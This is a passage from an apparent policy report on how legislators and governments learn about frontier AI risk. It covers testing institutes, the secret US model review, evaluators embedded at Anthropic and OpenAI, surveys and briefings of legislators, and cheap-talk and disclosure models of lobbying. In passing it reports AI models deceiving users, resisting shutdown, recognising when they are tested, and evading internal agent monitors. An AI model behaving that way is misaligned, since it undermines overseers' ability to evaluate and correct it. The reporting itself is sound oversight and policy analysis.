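Money affects whom the centre can hire. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, told a House hearing in July that people able to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He hoped to attract them for "tours of duty" in government. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has sponsored a bill that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. He thinks it will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre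 required. The House science committee advanced the bill unanimously, and its senior Democrat said she would have supported the larger sum.

CAISI also lacks a permanent head. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since.

UK AISI has far more money but also works by voluntary agreement. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic, an American company, released the model in June 2024, and shared the results with its American counterpart. The American institute announced its own access agreement with Anthropic two months later.

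The British institute has also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI says joint testing of this kind led to stronger safeguards. Officials who do this work learn where the protections fail. They would be unlikely to learn this from a system card, because a developer has good reason not to publish it in detail.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers to test advanced AI. It can ask a company for documents, and if those don't show whether the company is complying with the law, it can evaluate the company's model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. If a company refuses access or supplies misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

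Like the duty to report serious incidents, these powers apply to models on the EU market, so they may not cover an internal prototype. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what this means in practice.

A legal right to access a model is of little use to an agency with nobody able to test it. UK AISI has learned a good deal without such a right, by testing models with developers' consent. But a developer with something to hide is the most likely to refuse. The Commission could then require access, while UK AISI would have to rely on persuasion.

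### The secret American review

The executive order of June 2026 gave the American government another way to get access to unreleased models, through a voluntary 30-day review. A group led by the National Security Agency, the signals intelligence agency, was assigned to design the review (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). When the White House announced in August that the framework was ready, it would not say who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

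CBS News reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say which companies took part. But Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and he called the process "productive". So the review covered at least one of the year's most capable models, but the public does not know what the reviewers found.

*Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze that relays what three sources told Axios, says the government examines models in secure environments but exempts open-source ones. If that is right, the exemption is a serious gap, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after a bad test result but cannot recall copies of an open-source model that people have already downloaded.

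The review may also be less voluntary than it sounds. De Mooy notes that in the eight weeks after the order, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. She thinks the companies probably judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying. If so, the American government can get access without a legal right to it. But such pressure depends on what the administration in office wants, and it could fall hardest on a company that is out of favour.

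De Mooy accepts that some secrecy is reasonable. She proposes publishing the thresholds that trigger a review and keeping the test methods classified. American export rules worked this way for decades. They specified which encryption key lengths were controlled, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. Under her proposal, developers would know when the review applied to them, and outsiders could at least ask whether the government had followed its own rule. The best reasons for secrecy are that developers could train their models to pass a published test and that a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help criminals. These reasons justify hiding the test questions and some results, but hardly a company's participation.

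### CAISSI and the White House

The June order also led CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story, says that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, told the centre to stop while the government put the order into effect. The White House also told the centre to take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre's staff kept testing models internally. Some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

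In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

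Critics have some grounds to fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings. The director dismissed in April had worked at Anthropic, and some officials thought the White House removed him because of its feud with that company. David Sacks, one of the president's AI advisers, had warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, whoever carried it out. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a matter of national security that required secrecy and executive discretion. He thought this drew attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

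Those who expect the centre to gain prominence and money also have reasonable arguments. Kratsios had already told Congress that the centre could use more resources. A warning is more likely to affect a decision about a release if it comes from someone who works close to the decision-makers than from a small unit in a standards institute.

The critics AP cited did not point to any altered findings. But their fear is hard to test, because outsiders cannot compare the centre's conclusions with its evidence while it publishes neither. The hoped-for extra money had not arrived by November, when the budget was still $10 million. The order to stop publishing came months before the planned move, so the move cannot explain the silence. The Journal's sources linked the order to national security and a struggle within the administration over who should evaluate models.

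In June OpenAI published a policy blueprint calling for CAISSI to have more resources and responsibilities, and Hindustan Times reports that companies including OpenAI had talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's power. This was lobbying for the government to know more, which counts against the simplest version of the complaint that lobbying keeps officials ignorant. It may also have been in OpenAI's commercial interest, since the company had worked with the centre for years and analysts thought developers might worry that security officials would delay their releases. The lobbying did not prevent the halt to publication or secure a larger budget by November.

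### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could observe internal deployment, but they come from private organisations, and officials learn only what the evaluators are allowed to publish or pass on.

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic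 cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the withheld information.

These terms are much better than the ones METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, and public pressure may have contributed to them. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared leaks of trade secrets and were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Someone familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

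Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. The company is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Legislators can read METR's reviews of two other parts of that report, on misalignment and on automated research, which METR had published by 5 November.

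OpenAI had tried a more restrictive arrangement in the summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

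On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give them some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not to drop a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently.

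The other projects are narrower. METR's first assessment covers one large training run, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Zvi welcomed the projects but argued that they fell well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

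Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed made a similar complaint. They may hold a grudge, but they had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face attack and knew how the company dealt with outsiders. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week, although Altman had promised much more. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with longer projects to follow. By late November, Anthropic had come closer than OpenAI to keeping its promise, at least for METR.

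Governments still need their own testers even if companies have embedded evaluators, because the companies choose the evaluators and, as AP notes, can limit their access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing has if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. Signatories of the White House Accord have also agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. One answer to Koepke is that a government tester could check the work of evaluators the companies selected, though it would need its own access to do so.

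### Do test results reach legislators?

Members of Congress decide how much money CAISSI gets and whether it will have a basis in law, yet they may not know what it has found. Any aide could read the centre's assessments while it published them, but after June members had to ask for them.

Legislators get even less information from the new review. Nobody has to publish the results, so a senator cannot look up whether a particular model went through it. The executive can brief legislators privately, and may have briefed some without the public knowing. But the House members who complained in September about relying on the companies' own reporting do not appear to have had an adequate substitute. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, had already reported in August that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy.

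Hearings help a little. Kratsios told the House science committee in July that CAISI needed money, which was useful for setting its budget. But a public hearing is a poor place to discuss a classified test, and members can ask only about problems they know of or suspect.

De Mooy describes a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. This would have helped with events like those of the summer. As she describes it, though, the bill would not require the department to pass on ordinary test results, such as a finding that a new model is much better at hacking than the last one.

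British legislators have one advantage, because UK AISI publishes some of its findings, which they can read without a briefing. In the EU, the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect the trade secrets of companies that answer the Commission's requests, so Members of the European Parliament cannot expect to see everything the AI Office sees.

The White House gave the order that stopped CAISSI's reports, while OpenAI was asking officials to preserve the centre's power. Companies may still welcome some of this secrecy, and OpenAI clearly wanted control over what METR published.

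## What do legislators know and believe about the risk?

We found no good survey of what members of Congress, or of any other national legislature, know or believe about superintelligence. Researchers and pollsters have questioned local officials, state legislators, congressional aides and national security staff, but usually about other aspects of AI. The rest of the evidence comes from members' public statements, campaigners who have briefed them, and how Congress reacted to the warnings of 2026.

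### Surveys of officials

The most careful surveys are now dated. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on two random samples of elected county, municipal and township officials, with 524 respondents in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Across the two samples, slightly more than half said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their jobs, while about 30% said they would.

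The question is unusually direct, but it measures officials' confidence as much as their knowledge. Most of them also thought their local governments were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to study the subject. Even so, the share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

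*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports an even earlier survey of state legislators, from December 2021. The survey was emailed to 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices replied, a response rate of about 2%. Those who replied were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Among them, 73% thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and 65% wanted to start regulating at once. Privacy and bias were the main worries at the time, so these answers are weak evidence of what legislators thought about superintelligence.

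Jacobson and colleagues also asked legislators which groups it was most important to listen to. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions, both parties on average ranked academics second out of seven groups. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building the government's own AI expertise. If that difference has lasted, a legislature's technical knowledge may depend partly on which party controls its budget.

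More recent polls are mostly about using or regulating AI. In March 2026, 40 of the 132 members of the Ohio General Assembly answered an anonymous questionnaire. According to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026), most respondents used AI in their legislative work, but there was confusion about how to regulate it and who should. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional aides in another poll wanted a combination of federal and state rules. An aide could hold that view without having thought about superintelligence.

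The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. AI ranked level with experts and web searches. Some officials may therefore be learning about AI from the products of the companies they oversee, though the question was not limited to AI as a topic.

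Only one of the recent surveys asked in detail about superintelligence, and most of its respondents were not legislators. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of them expected systems like AGI by 2032, with superintelligence roughly five years later. The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

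The respondents were familiar with the subject. More than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 87% had served in the US government or still did. But the Institute for Security and Technology lists experience in Congress, whether as a member, an aide or an employee of a support agency, for only 17% of them, which is fewer than 20 people. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey, so the wording and choice of respondents deserve a close look. Alarm about the July attack cannot explain the answers, because the fieldwork ended the day before Hugging Face announced it.

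In a foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the think tank's head, Philip Reiner, argued that national security practitioners had largely reached the right judgement but that their institutions had not acted on it. Legislators have many other subjects to follow and may not have reached the same judgement.

### What members of Congress say in public

A volunteer project comes closer to covering all of Congress. *what washington says about agi*, posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, used one AI model to search for every member's public statements on AI and a second to score them. Roughly 20 members appeared to take AGI seriously. The search found no substantial quotations about AI for 151 members.

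The 20 included members of both parties, but they were not all worried about the same thing. Several Republicans and at least one Democrat spoke mainly about losing a race to China. The members most concerned about a threat to humanity were mostly Democrats.

The author checked the quotations and spot-checked the scores but called the scores noisy, and some look too high. Representative Eric Burlison is on the list for saying that AI would probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, which someone could believe without expecting anything like AGI. The method also cannot distinguish a member who has read widely about the subject but kept quiet from one who has never considered it. The list is therefore better evidence of how many members were willing to talk about AGI than of how many understood it.

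The number of members willing to discuss the subject may have grown since then. The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, counted 39 current members of Congress (about 7%) who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, 18 of them Republicans and 21 Democrats. This count and the earlier one used different methods, so comparing them does not show whether the number grew.

Three of the members most concerned about safety have some technical training. Bill Foster, a physicist, used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s. Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer is studying for a master's in machine learning. Three people are too few to show that understanding the technology would make legislators worry more, and Beyer may have enrolled because he was already interested.

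In June 2025, an unnamed policy adviser had the impression that members of Congress generally did not believe AI companies that said they were working on superintelligence, with some important exceptions. The adviser's impression is reported in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. The supplement also describes frequent meetings with policymakers in Washington who thought the companies had their systems under control.

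Both impressions come from people trying to warn about the risk, and both are more than a year old. If the adviser was right, though, the companies had not hidden their aim from Congress, and members had heard it but discounted it, perhaps because technology companies often make big promises.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has the most detailed account of what legislators say when someone explains the risk to them in person. It began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024 and asked them to support a public statement. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians from across the political spectrum had done so. They would make up less than a tenth of Westminster's members even if all of them sat there.

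The person who leads this work had by then given more than 140 briefings, to more than 100 parliamentarians and to the prime minister's office. She reported that many of them had been unfamiliar with the subject a year earlier. They were most surprised by the basic fact that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to do so. A legislator who thinks someone wrote the bad behaviour into the software will probably also think someone can simply remove it.

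She had expected party to matter more than it did. Meetings depended more on whether the parliamentarian had a background in computer science, had worked on problems such as the environment that require countries to cooperate, or had a child in the technology industry. British members typically have two to five staff, who must cover the constituency as well as everything that passes through Parliament. They have little time to find technical papers and work out what they mean.

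Politicians also misjudged what their colleagues would accept. When ControlAI first circulated its draft, members and their staff predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 people later did. Some members may therefore have kept quiet because they overestimated how embarrassing it would be to speak up, which would make public statements a poor guide to private belief.

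The signatures are weaker evidence of belief than they appear. The statement opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, which even someone who doubts the risk can accept as true. A member who signs shows some sympathy with the campaign, but she may think the chance of disaster is small, or just want more regulation.

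Comparing the number of signatures with the number of briefings does not give a success rate, because other ControlAI staff also brief politicians, and a member can hear about the statement from a colleague and sign without a meeting.

The account could make legislators as a whole look better or worse informed than they are. Members who agree to an hour on superintelligence are probably more curious than average, so those who declined may know even less. But members who already have good advice on AI have less need of a briefing from a campaign group, so ControlAI may be meeting unusually uninformed members. Politicians are also practised at looking interested, and a visitor can easily mistake courtesy for surprise or agreement.

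ControlAI also has an incentive to report that legislators know little and that briefings work, because it needs donors and volunteers to believe both. Its account may still be accurate, and the surprise about programming is too specific to dismiss. But to find out how typical it is, a researcher with no stake in the answer would have to ask a random sample of members the same questions before and after a briefing.

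ControlAI says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of the US Congress and their staff. A single office could have received several of them, so the figure does not show how many members have heard the argument.

### Congress in 2026

In April, shortly after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, members of a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with company executives and academics. According to AP, many members openly worried about Mythos, but they also raised a wide range of other concerns. One asked about pornographic images that use real people's likenesses, another about civil servants putting sensitive data into chatbots, and a third about AI's energy use. Representative John McGuire feared that a model might refuse, on moral grounds, to let the American military use lethal force.

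Burlison praised a company's automated factories and asked how districts could attract AI firms. Eli Crane, another Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work."

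Some members were thus already thinking about loss of control in the spring. But a member who says he is worried about AI may mean deepfakes or electricity prices, and pollsters who asked only whether legislators were concerned would put him in the same group as Crane.

On 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as the first such call from a prominent American politician.

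News of Jacob Coxon's resignation reached many more members. He had worked at Anthropic for four months and gave up his shares to leave. On 8 September he posted that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Solender counted dozens of members, mostly Democrats, who then called for urgent action.

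Members of Congress quickly made proposals. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Lieu was promoting a bill, written with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Ro Khanna suggested a new federal agency and, as Semafor reported, certification for new models. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television, "This is scary stuff."

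Coxon's post contained no test results. The METR and Redwood review of the Hugging Face attack, published less than two weeks earlier, contained far more that a legislator could check. Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the attack that week, and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about it. But many other members spoke up only after Coxon gave up his job and his shares. His sacrifice is some evidence that he meant what he said, but it does not show that he is right about the technology.

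Some members doubted Coxon. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times, reports that Cruz shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. David Sacks, the White House adviser, did the same. Coxon said that the decision to leave was his own. A senior Democrat on one committee, who spoke anonymously, told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and said that people with such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker accepted, however, that Congress needed to understand AI better.

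It is hard to tell whether that Democrat had considered the evidence and rejected it or had just found the conclusion absurd. The alarmed members' reasons are also unclear, because in most of their statements they repeat the warning without saying which evidence persuaded them or what would change their minds.

Sanders wrote to colleagues that Congress was "far behind where we should be" and invited senators to the private briefing on 16 September. Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra had one hour in total to speak. Stan noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. That protected senators from companies' accounts of their own incidents. But all three speakers were known for studying or warning about the dangers, so a skeptical senator would have had to look elsewhere for arguments against alarm.

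Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, demanded a classified briefing that month for a different purpose. Outside experts, who can explain what is public, cannot tell senators what government testers found in an unreleased model. His request suggests that even he did not think he had that information, or at least thought that most senators did not.

On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in tests "will soon provide almost no evidence" about how they will act in new situations. He added that the models in the Hugging Face attack had apparently received reasonable-looking scores on tests of whether they followed their developers' intentions.

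He also told them that researchers were losing the ability to follow a model's reasoning through its chain of thought. His immediate advice was to require the industry to be much more open and to cut the share of computing power that companies use for AI research, for example to 10%. The prediction about tests is his own, and evaluators may find ways to make a test look like ordinary use. But a senator who followed the argument would know to ask, when a company next presented a good score, whether the model could tell it was being tested.

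Members were still asking for first-hand information after the November elections, as Casar did when Axios reported on dissent inside Anthropic and OpenAI. By the end of November, few members could have missed the general warning, but they had heard much less about how particular unreleased models behaved.

### Had most politicians never heard from a researcher?

Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, told the Journal that Coxon's warning was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher".

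AI researchers have addressed Congress several times. In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists in the field, testified about the dangers of advanced AI to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Senator Blumenthal, with Senator Hawley as its senior Republican. That autumn, Senator Schumer held nine closed forums on AI for senators, including one on extreme risks. In September 2024, the same subcommittee heard from Helen Toner and from William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had resigned over safety.

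House members also heard the argument about superintelligence, in their case from Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, at a 2025 hearing. Representative Jill Tokuda asked him whether a country losing control of its AI could leave the whole world to contend with an independent AI. Her colleague Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members, according to Transformer.

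Silverman's remark is therefore wrong about the members who sat on those panels, who include some of the most active members in September 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal had listened to Bengio three years before they took up the Hugging Face attack. But the remark may still be right about most of the 535 members of Congress. A subcommittee usually has about a dozen members, some of whom leave hearings early, and the rest of Congress learns what was said only if members or their staff look it up.

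Johnson's reaction in 2025 sounds much like the reactions to Coxon more than a year later. Either the earlier warning did not spread beyond the people who heard it, or it faded as members went back to other work. Either would be a reason to doubt that one more hearing would keep Congress well informed for long.

### Who does the technical reading?

The anonymous Democrat who doubted Coxon wanted a select committee on AI, saying it "would be a waste" to have their own staff learn a lot about AI when such a panel could do the work for everyone. There is a good case for sharing experts among 535 offices, and Congress once had an agency for this purpose.

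The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work. The office wrote roughly 750 reports on subjects from missile defence to genetics, and by the 1990s it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of around $22 million a year. A new Republican majority stopped its funding, and it closed in September 1995. Critics complained that it duplicated other agencies' work and that its studies often arrived too late for the decisions they were meant to inform. Defenders valued it because members of both parties could argue from the same facts.

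The OTA's slowness would be a bigger problem now, because a study could take more than a year and a developer may release several new models in that time. A revived office would need to publish short assessments and keep updating them.

Two other agencies do part of OTA's old job. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019. The team soon had more than 100 of the agency's roughly 3,500 people, and it writes full technology assessments and two-page explainers. The Congressional Research Service has around 600 staff, who answer members' questions in confidence and write neutral reports that make no recommendations. Both agencies cover every subject Congress deals with, so only a small share of these people work on AI.

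Neither agency tests frontier models as CAISSI does. GAO has a legal right to most federal agencies' records, with exceptions for some intelligence matters. It could examine how CAISSI works and report to Congress, even while the centre publishes nothing. It has no similar general right to private AI companies' records.

Individual offices also hire specialists or borrow them, sometimes as fellows paid by outside organisations. An office with a good specialist may be far better informed than other offices. When the specialist leaves, the office loses much of that knowledge, which a permanent agency would not lose so easily.

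The British Parliament has had its own Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology since 1989. The office serves both Houses with a small staff and visiting doctoral students. It is best known for its briefings of about four pages, which outside experts review before publication. A briefing of that length suits a member with two aides much better than a 200-page system card. The office works from published research and interviews, so it can explain UK AISI's public findings to an MP but cannot tell her what the institute left out.

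## How can lobbying change what officials learn?

A legislator with two aides depends on other people to find and explain technical material, and company lobbyists are among those who offer to help. Economists, political scientists and legal scholars have described several ways this can change what she learns, for better or worse. Most of their theories predate modern AI and are not about any particular industry. The theories differ mainly in whether they assume she can check what a lobbyist tells her and whether she can ask anyone else.

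### Claims that officials cannot check

Suppose a developer tells an official that its unreleased model needs only light regulation. The official has no way to test the model, and the developer loses nothing by exaggerating. Economists call this cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that it can still be informative if the two sides want similar enough things.

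Suppose the right strictness of a safety rule is a number between 0 (no rule) and 1 (the strictest possible). The developer knows this number, but the official thinks every value is equally likely. The official's loss is the square of her error, so a rule that is off by 0.2 is four times as bad as one that is off by 0.1. The developer wants a rule that is laxer than the right one by an amount b, and the official knows this.

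If b is 0.1, the developer cannot credibly tell the official exactly how strict the rule should be. If she believed its figure, a developer that knew the right strictness was 0.6 would say 0.5 and get the rule it wanted. She would expect that and add 0.1 back, so the developer would say 0.4 instead, and she would soon learn nothing from its figures.

A vaguer message can be honest. Suppose the developer says only whether the number is below or above a cut-off, c. If the official hears "below", her best choice is the middle of that range, c/2. If she hears "above", it is (1 + c)/2. For the developer to tell the truth on both sides of the cut-off, it must be indifferent between the two rules when the right number is exactly c. At that point it wants c − b, which must therefore lie halfway between them:

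c − b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

This gives c = ½ + 2b, or 0.7 when b is 0.1. The developer can credibly say only "below 0.7" or "above 0.7", and the official then picks 0.35 or 0.85.

With no message, she would pick 0.5, and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. With the message, it falls to (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031. (The right number falls in a range of length L with probability L, and picking the middle leaves an average squared error of L²/12.)

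The developer can send more precise messages only as the gap between the two sides' interests, b, gets smaller. Dean (2017) derives the general solution in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, which allows p different messages only if 2bp(p − 1) is less than 1. The developer could send three different messages if b were 0.05, and seven if it were 0.01. Once b reaches 0.25, the cut-off reaches 1 and the developer can convey nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in one of the 1982 proofs, but the theorem stands.

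In this example, lobbying does not make rules laxer on average. The official picks 0.35 seven times in ten and 0.85 the other three times, which averages 0.5, the rule she would have chosen anyway. But lobbying still does harm, because her rule fits each case less well than it would if she knew the truth. The developer loses too, since it would do better if it could commit to being honest before it knows what its tests will show. This gives a company a selfish reason to let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic did with METR.

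"Above 0.7" is also much more precise than "below 0.7". A company known to want lax rules therefore tells officials more when it asks for strict ones, which is a reason to take AI executives' warnings seriously. But some critics suspect that large AI companies want strict rules because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. If so, officials would learn more from the large companies' reassurances than from their warnings.

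The official in this example knows the developer's bias and always allows for it. A trusting official would almost always set a rule about 0.1 too lax, but her expected loss would be only about 0.01, less than the suspicious official's 0.031. Suspicion therefore does more harm than trust when the bias is small, though with a large bias, such as 0.5, trusting the developer is worse than ignoring it. These comparisons treat a rule that is too lax as no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount, and many people who worry about superintelligence would reject that assumption.

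Altman's remark in August about misalignment in OpenAI's unreleased models may have been vague because nobody can check the company's claims, or because he did not yet know the details.

A developer may also choose not to investigate a risk. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018), the sender has to pay to learn about a problem, and the receiver cannot see how much the sender has learned. A sender who planned to hide the details would save money by never looking for them, so in equilibrium the sender reports everything it knows. An official could therefore deal with a candid company and still be poorly informed. This is more of a worry for safety tests that would only bring developers trouble than for tests they run for commercial reasons, such as tests of coding ability.

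### Evidence that a company can withhold

A developer takes a risk if it lies about the result of a test that an outsider could rerun, but it can still keep the result to itself. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied cases like this. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes them as cases in which people can withhold information but cannot lie.

In theory, the company with the safest result publishes it to stand out. Officials then think slightly worse of every company that has published nothing, so the company with the next safest result publishes too. This continues until only the company with the worst result is left, with nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises the reasoning as a "worst-case" inference from silence. If unravelling always worked,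 officials could learn every company's result without a disclosure law.

In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye pointed out that silence reveals a company is hiding bad news only if others know it has information to disclose. Suppose there are 1,000 AI models, of which 100 are dangerous. Developers test some of them and publish only the results that show a model is safe. If a developer has published nothing about a model, an official can't tell whether it tested the model and found it dangerous or never tested it.

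If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and developers publish only safe results, testing half of the models produces 450 published results. Of the 550 models with no published result, 100 are dangerous, so the lack of a result raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to only 18%. If developers test nine models in ten, the probability rises to 53% (100 out of 190). If they test every model, it rises to 100%.

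In the first case, an official who intervenes only when danger is more likely than not would leave the silent developers alone, including 50 that had tested their models and knew they were dangerous. The official can't distinguish these 50 from developers that haven't tested their models. A law could make the difference visible by requiring developers to declare which models they have tested, even if it let them keep the results secret. The official would then know that all 50 models with a declared test and no published result were dangerous, while the other 500 would each still have a 10% chance of being dangerous. But developers might respond by testing less, so the law would probably also have to require the tests.

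Officials know that frontier developers test models before releasing them, so they should be suspicious when a system card omits a well-known test. They know much less about internal models and near misses. As long as OpenAI did not disclose the Medicare breach, Australian officials could infer nothing from its silence, because they had no reason to suspect that a breach had occurred.

The unravelling argument also assumes that publishing has no downside and that every company wants to look safe. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) drops these assumptions and gives each sender a private gain or loss from disclosure. When others are unsure how large that gain or loss is, senders may systematically disclose bad news. This model fits AI better, because one developer might withhold a hacking result whose details would help criminals, while another might publish an embarrassing result to earn a reputation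 for candour. Officials therefore cannot treat silence as proof of danger, or one frank admission as proof that the company is hiding nothing else.

A developer with 20 test results can also publish only the best five. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice and that AI suppliers can advertise good benchmark scores while under-reporting safety risks. If no outsider can rerun a test, the result in a system card is close to cheap talk, however technical the card looks. Lying in a system card may still carry some risk, since the European Commission, for example, can fine a company for supplying misleading information.

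Lobbying can change what officials learn when a company opposes a law that would make it disclose its results, or when its lobbyist shows an official only the favorable ones. A company can also withhold results without lobbying.

### Money as a signal

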